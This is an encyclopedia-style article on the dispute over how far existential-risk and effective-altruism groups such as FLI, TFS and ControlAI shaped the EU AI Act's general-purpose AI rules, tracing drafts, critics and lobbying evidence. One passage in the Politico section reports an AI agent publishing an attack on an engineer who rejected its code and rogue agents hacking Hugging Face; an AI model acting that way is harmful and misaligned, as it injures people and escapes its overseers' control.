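# The dispute over existential-risk and effective-altruism groups' influence on the EU AI Act

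## The AI Act's general-purpose AI rules and the groups that lobbied for them

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's legislators adopted it in 2024. Between those dates, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), The Future Society (TFS) and several smaller non-profits lobbied for it to bind the developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Politico and other critics argued that a small, wealthy network worried about human extinction had gained too much influence over the law. The groups replied that they had lobbied openly, alongside other civil-society organisations and against far richer companies.

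### How the rules took shape

Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The Commission writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle a position on it, and then all three negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Governments take six-month turns holding the Council presidency, and the government holding it drafts the compromises. The early versions of the general-purpose rules are therefore named after the countries that held the presidency.

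The Commission modelled its proposal on product-safety law. It sorted AI by use into four levels of risk, which Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter describe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The law would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, would carry most of the obligations, a third level would carry only transparency duties, and everything else would carry none. A system's level depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use for which its provider offers it. That purpose is clear for software built to rank CVs, but a large language model can rank CVs, draft contracts and debug code, and its developer need not have any one of these uses in mind. Gstrein and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to place at any level of risk.

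In *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, Lee and Chaudhry call the 2021 AI Act proposal "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI" and add that few people outside the field had then heard the term.

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, proposed exempting general-purpose AI systems. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key recital (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law), which says that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not in itself trigger any duty. Under a new Article 52a, a company would legally become the "provider" if it marketed a general-purpose system under its own name for a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use. For example, a hospital supplier that turned a language model into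 a triage tool would be responsible for the tool, and the model's developer would have no duties to the authorities.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with three new articles. A general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose, or as a component of a high-risk system, would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity. The draft left out automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because these are hard to design before anyone has settled on a use. Developers would check their own compliance, keep the paperwork for ten years and help companies building on their systems to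 comply.

The French draft also had large gaps. It exempted small and medium-sized firms, and any developer could avoid the requirements by stating in the instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer that later detected a trend of misuse had to act against it.

EU governments adopted the Council's agreed position on 6 December 2022, under a Czech presidency and six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position was weaker than the French text in one important respect. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only through an implementing act, which is secondary legislation that would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The governments therefore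 postponed deciding what would apply.

By the time the Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 (499 to 28, with 93 abstentions), ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI a matter of public argument. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had stopped trying to extend the high-risk rules and had written a separate regime for "foundation models". They defined these, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, as models "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) stresses that such a model would not count as high-risk by default, though its developer would owe the duties in a new Article 28b. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, explained, as Gstrein and colleagues report, that some faults, such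 as bias in a model's language, arise early in development, and that the Parliament wanted developers to look for them at that stage through testing and documentation, whatever the model's eventual use. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists further duties for generative models, whose developers would have to disclose that content is AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

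The trilogues then nearly collapsed over these rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models themselves in a joint paper. They wanted the Act to regulate how AI is used, and wanted model developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France's position had changed greatly since its own draft eighteen months earlier. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain, which held the Council presidency that autumn, among the governments that contested the Parliament's position. When negotiators began the fifth trilogue in December, a note from the Council of the EU (2023) still listed foundation models and general-purpose AI among the topics they had to agree on.

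Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. The deal kept binding duties for the developers of all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for developers of the most capable models. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

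### What the Act requires of model developers

The final text replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", defined as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

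Every provider of such a model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as consolidated in July 2026:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
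- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights-holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) made public, are exempt from the documentation duties but must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a trilogue draft from the last days of the negotiation, already exempted open models from all but a few listed articles.

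Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", as measured by technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since capability is hard to measure, *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many at full speed. The figure is a proxy, and a provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding it. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024),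 only "a handful of companies" made models in this class in 2024.

Those companies take on further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Providers can show that they meet these duties, and those in Article 53, by following an approved code of practice or by other adequate means that satisfy the Commission.

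The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society at large, whether the harm has already happened or is reasonably foreseeable, if it can spread widely through the many products built on one model. It also covers a significant impact on the EU market due merely to a model's reach. The definition does not mention human extinction, but Recital 110 lists, among other examples, help with making chemical or biological weapons and failures of human control over a model, both central worries for the groups that lobbied. It also lists disinformation and harmful bias, which worry many of their critics.

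According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the rules for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrections and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

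### The groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014. It works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, and has campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as AI. It is best known for its March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Its work on EU law began earlier. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, it commented on the Commission's preliminary white paper before any draft law existed. It published a position paper on the proposal in August 2021, and its list of key documents includes a civil-society letter on general-purpose AI from October 2022. It now has an office in Brussels.

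FLI also runs a website with the full text of the Act, article by article, and a fortnightly newsletter about it. Both serve readers who may have no interest in FLI's campaigns.

TFS also began in 2014, at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. It is registered in the United States and works more like a think tank than a campaign group, drafting proposals on how governments should oversee AI. It already had people working in Brussels when the Commission published the 2021 proposal. Catastrophic risk is one of its several concerns.

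ControlAI became involved only in the last weeks of the trilogues, when it campaigned publicly against the attempt to take foundation models out of the Act. Andrea Miotti founded the London group in 2023 to campaign against the risk of extinction from advanced AI. It works as a pressure group does, through advertising, petitions and letters to politicians.

Smaller organisations, including the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, surround these three. Some are still working on the law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which FLI publishes, that TFS, Pour Demain and the French AI-safety centre CeSIA have written to EU leaders asking for full enforcement of the general-purpose rules, with checks on what providers declare about themselves.

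### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Critics of these groups often use the terms *existential risk* and *effective altruism* as if they meant the same thing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. It emerged around 2010, largely among philosophers and donors in Oxford, and much of its money goes to causes like fighting malaria and improving the treatment of farm animals. Part of the movement prioritizes reducing risks from advanced AI.

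*Longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, led many effective altruists to focus on existential risk. The argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average. If a hundred trillion people might live in the future, and their lives count as much as ours, the same policy is worth a hundred million lives, and hardly any other use of the money would do as much good. Objectors doubt that anyone can estimate such small probabilities, or deny that people who may never exist have this kind of claim on us.

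Concern for people alive today would be reason enough to regulate a technology that had a real chance of killing everyone. A group's worry about extinction therefore does not show that it is longtermist, let alone part of EA.

The groups' ties to effective altruism (EA) vary. Training for Good, a small non-profit that acknowledges its origins in the EA movement, ran a fellowship that prepared young people for jobs in EU technology policy, but it did not lobby on the Act. FLI does not present itself as an EA organisation, but it has ties to the movement. Tallinn is a prominent funder of work on existential risk, and in 2015 FLI took a grant from Open Philanthropy, then EA's largest funder. TFS does not call itself an EA organisation either, and its connection is mainly funding from donors who share the movement's concern with AI. ControlAI shares the fear of extinction but keeps its distance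 from EA.

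## What the critics allege and how the groups answer

Three sets of critics have attacked FLI, TFS and their allies, or the rules they wanted, for largely separate reasons. Journalists asked who paid for the lobbying and what the donors believed. AI companies objected to rules on models and mostly ignored the groups that wanted those rules. Digital-rights organisations and some policy researchers feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from discrimination, working conditions and democracy.

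### Politico's report of November 2022

Shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Politico published a report that presented FLI as a Musk-backed lobby. The news site NEWS.am, which retold the report at length, links the group to "a controversial ideology popular among tech billionaires", meaning effective altruism. According to Politico, FLI had influenced some of the most contested parts of the AI Act over the previous year. Some people worried that FLI's focus on unlikely threats could distract from more pressing ones.

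The report also acknowledged that most people agreed FLI had been effective with a Brussels team of only three, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, called its staff pragmatic and credited them with legal and technical expertise. He found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but thought they raised many good points.

One of the campaigns Politico described was about manipulation rather than extinction. The Commission's proposal banned AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" methods. Mark Brakel, a former diplomat who was FLI's director of European policy, thought this wording left loopholes. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, was also pushing for a broader ban.

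Brakel answered the charge of chasing unlikely threats by saying that the failures had already begun. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he told Politico, adding that more powerful systems might do worse. His examples are weak. If he meant the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, conventional flight-control software was at fault, and researchers still dispute how much algorithms contributed to the riot.

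There were better examples in 2026. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an AI agent that published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Uuk reports that rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, expects more such incidents. These cases show that loss of control over AI systems is no longer a remote risk, though not that it could lead to extinction.

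The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that Musk gave it money. Galef (2015) announced the gift on FLI's site in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, saying it would pay for research on keeping AI beneficial. On its *Finances* page, FLI now describes Musk's contribution as seed funding for the first academic grant programme in AI safety. It names Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who made a large unconditional gift in 2021, as its biggest donor "by far", and says he has no role in its decisions. FLI also refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's own.

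This fairly answers the suspicion that Musk directs FLI's lobbying. It accounts less fully for his support, since FLI does not disclose the total of his donations or the date of the last one, and Politico still considered him FLI's most prominent patron in 2022.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

The companies base their objection on the Commission's original design, which sorted AI by how people use it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, defended that design in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He argued that governments ban malware without regulating the programming language C, which people can use to write it. He considered a language model a more abstract tool of the same kind, and saw nothing in its behaviour that justified a new kind of law.

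Fortune (2023) reported that the plan France, Germany and Italy put forward in November 2023 would apply the Act to OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not to GPT-4, the model that powered it. Fortune also reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, was leading the company's lobbying.

Trade associations objected in particular to heavier duties for the most capable models. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), six technology associations complained that the criteria for "high impact" models were "not clearly linked to the level of risk" of the systems that companies might build on them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) went further and said that nobody could measure high impact at all. The associations had a point, because even a perfect measure of capability would be only a loose guide to harm. A small model that screens benefit claims may do much more harm than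 a huge one that people use to write birthday poems.

Some of their other arguments were weaker. DIGITALEUROPE cited Commission data showing that a firm of 50 people could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. That cost comes from the rules on high-risk uses, which DIGITALEUROPE supported, so it is hardly an argument against duties for model developers. After the December deal, its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, complained of a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models", according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* (2023). But France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, and the Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. Only the special tier for the most capable models was new that autumn.

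None of these statements mentions FLI, TFS or effective altruism. Mensch came closest in a later podcast interview. According to a summary on TubeGraph, he attributed the Act's computing thresholds to lobbying, but the summary does not identify the lobbyists. A company can think a rule is foolish without thinking that a particular network put it there, so the industry's objections are evidence about the rule's merits but very little evidence about whether the groups had too much influence.

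The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in *Protect the EU AI Act*, which appeared while negotiators were deadlocked over the three governments' plan. Its main argument is that only a model's developer can correct the model's faults at the source. Suppose a developer trains a model on text that associates certain surnames with crime. A small firm that rents the model to build a recruitment tool can test the tool and filter some of its output, but it cannot clean the training data or retrain the model. Every other firm building on that model has the same problem. FLI therefore wanted compulsory testing of the model itself, both by the developer and by outsiders.

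FLI also rejected the idea that a model is not a product, noting that OpenAI and others charge for access to theirs. It compared the claim that general-purpose AI is a neutral tool, like a hammer, to the gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people. FLI objected to the voluntary codes that the three governments preferred, pointing out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation and that the Commission had been unable to stop it.

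Small firms made part of this case themselves. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body representing about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, has no evident connection with the existential-risk groups. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* says that members cannot afford to train general-purpose models and depend on a handful of companies for access. The Alliance therefore wanted obligations shared along the whole chain from developer to user. When the three governments proposed self-regulation, it warned that the "responsibility of compliance" would shift to firms like its members, as Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* reports. It asked for independent assessment of the large developers, which is more than the final Act requires.

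Mensch was right that testing a model cannot show that every product built on it is safe. The safety of a hospital's triage tool, for example, also depends on the hospital's patients, staff and procedures. But his analogies do not show that the model should go unregulated. EU law already requires approval of the engines themselves for diggers and other non-road machinery, to limit their exhaust. And a capable language model might add to what its user knows about pathogens, which a C compiler does not. These points support some duties for both models and the products built on them, as the final Act imposes. They do not settle how heavy the duties on models should be, or whether computing power is a good way to decide who has them.

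### Whether catastrophe displaced present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has made the most detailed argument that worry about extinction displaces other concerns. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. But they write that one framework "is designed to override the other", because they think that in longtermist arithmetic no violation of a living person's rights can count for much against the number of people who might live in the future.

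Loi and colleagues also suspect a bias in what longtermists study. Human rights violations might erode democracy, and weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to human survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but it is harder to model and gets far less attention. They say the claim needs empirical research. They name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy and say Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but they do not claim that either organisation changed the AI Act.

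The Brussels think tank CEPS made a related case just after the December deal. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) argues that longtermists would rather discuss a hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals and employers use now, and that they want "the opposite of an AI Act that establishes concrete rules". That does not describe FLI or TFS, which spent years asking for binding rules. CEPS also says that longtermists give future effects a discount rate of zero. Many longtermists do refuse to give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later, but they can still discount for the chance that a predicted effect never happens.

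CEPS did not think longtermists had captured the law. It wrote that EU regulators "have not been swayed by the alarmism" and noted with relief that the Act did not mention human extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest reply to the displacement argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for FLI, which is a party to the dispute. They break the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it drives investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They find the claims "largely unsupported". For instance, they argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment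 boom, and that fear of extinction followed from the boom. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They concede there may be some trade-offs. A regulator worried about discrimination might prioritize removing bias from training data, while one worried about extinction might think this ineffective.

Much of their evidence is American, and it concerns attention in general rather than the text of the AI Act. It also does not fully answer Loi and colleagues, who object to the structure of longtermist reasoning. That objection matters for the AI Act only if the lobbyists acted on such reasoning. A lobbyist who put preventing extinction above everything else would have had little reason to work on the manipulation ban, except perhaps to win allies.

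If concern about catastrophe had displaced other concerns in the Act, its protection of rights should have weakened as its rules on AI models became stronger. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that something like this happened. He notes that the 2021 proposal used "safety" mainly for the safety of people, alongside their health and fundamental rights, whereas a Parliament press release of December 2023 spoke of ensuring that "AI in Europe is safe". He infers that the safety of people had become a lower priority. But a press release is poor evidence of what a law contains, and in the same sentence Parliament also promised respect for fundamental rights and democracy.

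Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says that AI executives used talk of extinction to distract politicians from documented harms while the EU was negotiating the Act. His main example is the March 2023 pause letter, which none of the executives who signed it acted on. But when FLI published the letter, it was lobbying to bring those executives' companies under the Act, which he thinks the letter was meant to weaken.

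He also notes that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to water down the Act. The Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, more than two years after that speech. The delay that followed did hurt the rights provisions. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 but now applies from 2 December 2027, as Uuk reports. The rules on general-purpose models are already in force. Having those rules apply first suits anyone who prioritises catastrophic risk, but the Commission justified the delay as relief for business, and the existential-risk groups have been asking for full enforcement.

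Rights organisations were unhappy with the December 2023 deal. SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2023) reports that it banned some practices, including systems that use biometric data to categorise people by race, religion or sexual orientation. EDRi (2023), a network of European digital-rights groups, acknowledged that "some fundamental rights protections have been won" but thought the Act fell short of its potential. Its adviser Ella Jakubowska told reporters that the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaigners, complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that most such surveillance would remain lawful.

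They complained mainly about policing and migration, where national governments wanted discretion. *What's not in the EU AI Act deal*, by the digital-rights group Access Now, calls the Act a concession "to industry and law enforcement" and does not blame groups worried about extinction.

Displacement could also have happened during the negotiations. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) says negotiators had two large disputes to settle at the same time, one over police use of AI and one over foundation models. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that they reached a provisional agreement on foundation models in a first session of 22 hours, and that the bans and biometric surveillance were still open the next day. The Parliament might have given ground on surveillance in return for rules on models, or might have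 been too tired to hold out. The order of the talks is consistent with these explanations, but it is equally consistent with negotiators taking the easier subject first, and no published account shows a trade.

The best evidence of displacement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted in several rounds after the Act was passed. The third draft, of March 2025, required developers of the most capable models to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* points out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to an optional one.

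The drafters argued that other laws, and other parts of the Act, dealt better with risks to rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), examines that claim provision by provision. A company can build a product on a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, because the Act classifies the product separately. Where those rules apply, the company must address only risks it can reduce through its own design or technical information, which may leave out bias inherited from the model. The Article 27 assessment covers only some users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

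CDT made the same argument about developers that FLI had used against the three governments' plan. It also disputed the drafters' assumption that discrimination does not arise from advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

Some existential-risk groups objected to the third draft. TFS and Pour Demain signed 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter asking the Commission to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images back on the compulsory list. They signed even though the draft already required developers to assess the dangers that worried them most. FLI did not sign, which may or may not indicate disagreement. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, two lobbying watchdogs blame large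 technology companies for weakening the Code and for the loss of protection against bias.

Under the final Code, published in July 2025, every signatory that develops such models must still assess the same four risks. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion over which of these to pursue. The Code therefore gives catastrophic risks a priority that the Act's definition of systemic risk does not. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) has since extended the charge to the officials who enforce the rules.

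## Whether the lobbying changed the law

Critics who say that FLI, TFS and their allies had too much influence on the AI Act assume that these groups influenced it at all. This is hard to establish, because many people wanted rules for general-purpose AI, and the groups could have got what they asked for without having caused it.

### How researchers measure influence

Political scientists mainly use three methods, and Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares their faults.

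*Preference attainment* compares what a lobbyist asked for with the text of the law. It can detect influence that left no visible trace, for example when all the lobbying was private. But it cannot easily separate influence from luck or the work of stronger allies, so it tends to overestimate the lobbyist's effect. It can also miss a success, because a group that only prevented a worse law will seem to have lost.

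How successful the lobbying was also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", meaning what would apply if no new law passed. Without the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models would have had no EU duties specific to AI. The December 2023 deal was a large gain for FLI compared with that outcome, but a loss compared with the Parliament's position of June 2023.

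*Process tracing* follows a proposal step by step, from the lobbyist's paper or meeting, through the lawmaker's reaction, to the draft. A complete chain is good evidence that the lobbying caused the change. But chains are seldom complete, and a researcher may take a missing document as a sign that there was no influence, which is why Dür thinks this method tends to underestimate influence. Closed trilogues make the problem worse. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim impact and officials like to deny it.

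A researcher can also ask insiders who influenced the law. Their answers cover every channel, public or private, but measure only what insiders believe. Politico's 2022 finding that most people thought FLI was effective is evidence of this kind, and it came a year before there was a final text to judge.

### FLI's requests and the final text

FLI set out its requests most fully in July 2023, as the trilogues were beginning. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) proposed wording article by article. The table compares its main requests with the adopted Act, and also includes the wider ban on manipulative AI that FLI had sought earlier.

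| What FLI asked for | What the Act says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition:** a broad one that covers foundation models and generative AI and does not depend on the scale of the training data | Article 3's definition rests on "significant generality"; large-scale training data is an example, not a condition | Won |
| **Duties on developers:** the Parliament's duties for all general-purpose AI, plus "know your customer" checks on the businesses using it, and automatic logging | All model developers have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open models; only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks; no customer checks or logging | Partly won |
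| **Third-party assessment:** certification by an accredited outside body before release | Developers evaluate their own models; the AI Office can also evaluate a model or have independent experts do so | Lost |
| **Loopholes:** no escape for developers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions | The duties on models apply whatever the instructions say | Won |
| **AI Office:** an independent EU body that consults civil society and gives vetted researchers access to models | An AI Office inside the Commission, with no general right of access for researchers | Partly won |
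| **Manipulation:** a ban that reaches beyond "subliminal" methods | Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | Won |

The groups won three of their requests, partly won two and lost one, but the requests were not equally important. Outside certification would probably have constrained companies most, because it would have let someone outside the company stop a release. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that in October 2023 negotiators were still considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most capable models. Negotiators had dropped the idea by December.

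Others had already asked for most of what FLI won. Brakel and Uuk described their definition as a combination of the Council's and the Parliament's. The Parliament had already dropped the loophole and proposed an AI Office, and Tudorache was pushing for a broader manipulation ban. FLI mostly failed when it asked for things neither institution had proposed, such as customer checks or certification by an outside body. The nearest thing to an exception is its proposal that developers share their release plans with the regulator, since Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.

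On this evidence, FLI backed the winning side in several arguments between the institutions and added little of its own. But by July 2023 it had been lobbying for two years, and it may already have influenced the positions it endorsed.

### Tiers and the computing threshold

The Future Society (TFS) made a proposal that more closely resembles the final Act. Its blueprint *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, argued for sorting general-purpose AI into tiers by risk, with different requirements for each. On 17 October, the press reported that negotiators were considering tiers, with a top class of "very capable" models. The final Act kept two tiers.

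FLI had argued in July against dividing general-purpose AI into classes with different burdens, because companies might arrange their business to fall into the lighter class. The two leading groups were therefore asking for slightly different laws.

Others also supported tiers. The Parliament had already singled out foundation models for extra duties in June, and Microsoft told governments on 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable models. TFS wanted tiers so that the top one could carry heavy duties, while Microsoft wanted to exempt the models below it. The order of events is consistent with TFS having influenced the negotiators, but no published document shows that they took the plan from its blueprint.

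So far as it has been traced, the history of the computing threshold suggests that the existential-risk groups were not its source. Wang (2025) follows the rules through successive drafts in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. The earliest threshold proposal Wang documents is in Microsoft's paper of 13 October. Google (2023) argued the same month that any extra tier should be based on performance tests, "not compute, user number or training data". Since Google rejected these three criteria together, negotiators were probably already discussing them, and Microsoft may have been backing an existing idea.

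President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October, required American developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A compromise text in Brussels on 20 November used the same threshold. In December the negotiators lowered it to 10^25, which extended the rules to models trained with a tenth as much computation.

FLI's July paper had not asked for a threshold. Mensch, the head of Mistral, later blamed lobbying for the thresholds. The documented evidence of a lobbyist's influence on them is strongest for Microsoft, which invested in Mistral in February 2024. But Wang does not examine the existential-risk groups, and so could have missed an earlier proposal from one of them.

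### The credit the groups claim

The groups themselves are less cautious about claiming influence. In a section of its *Annual Report 2022* headed "Advising the EU Presidency on the EU AI Act", the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it is proud of its "instrumental role" in getting general-purpose systems covered. According to FLI, it sent recommendations to the Commission in August 2021, Slovenia then excluded these systems, FLI "persevered", and France brought them back in May 2022. The section does not name any official FLI advised or identify any passage of the French draft that FLI suggested.

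FLI also says that the French provisions were in the text the Parliament passed in June 2023. This is misleading, because the Parliament had written a separate regime for foundation models and dropped the loophole in the French draft.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) other claims are vaguer. Its *Annual Report 2023* says that FLI "positively influenced US and EU policy development". In the May 2023 FLI newsletter *Progress on the EU AI Act!*, Jones (2023) welcomed a Parliament draft as "in line with" FLI's 2021 position paper. That wording does not claim that FLI influenced the draft.

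ControlAI claims the most influence over the law. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, a page about its work in November and December 2023, lists among the group's achievements that it "defeated" the exemption. The page does not name any government or negotiator that changed position because of the campaign.

Organisations that depend on donations have a reason to make such claims. Donors want to know that their money changed something, and they can rarely check what would have happened without it. Dür notes that associations may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, but that some groups play it down to avoid provoking opponents. FLI was under less financial pressure than most, since it raised only about $10,000 in 2022 and paid for its work from its endowment, but it still had supporters to impress. The claims may still be true, but they need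 support from someone with less to gain.

### Other explanations for the rules

The French draft came out six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT, the most obvious rival explanation, cannot account for it. The case for FLI's influence is strongest here, because FLI had raised the subject before most people in Brussels were thinking about it, and the French text moved in the direction FLI wanted.

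France also had its own reasons to reverse the Slovenian exclusion. Cédric O, who was the French minister for digital affairs in early 2022 and later lobbied for Mistral, told a technology conference in New York that year, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation" (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). A government with that attitude might have reversed the exclusion without FLI's encouragement.

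Much of what had been gained under the French presidency was lost by the end of 2022. Wang reports that 23 companies and research bodies, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency in November 2022 to delete the chapter on general-purpose AI, and that the US government had also objected to it. The Council then postponed deciding which requirements would apply to general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* says the Parliament had also postponed the question, and attributes both delays to lobbying by technology companies.

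ChatGPT's release is a much better explanation for what happened after the French draft than for the draft itself. In early 2023, the MEPs leading the work on the Act proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. In March the Italian data-protection authority ordered a temporary block on ChatGPT, and by June the Parliament had adopted its position on rules for foundation models.

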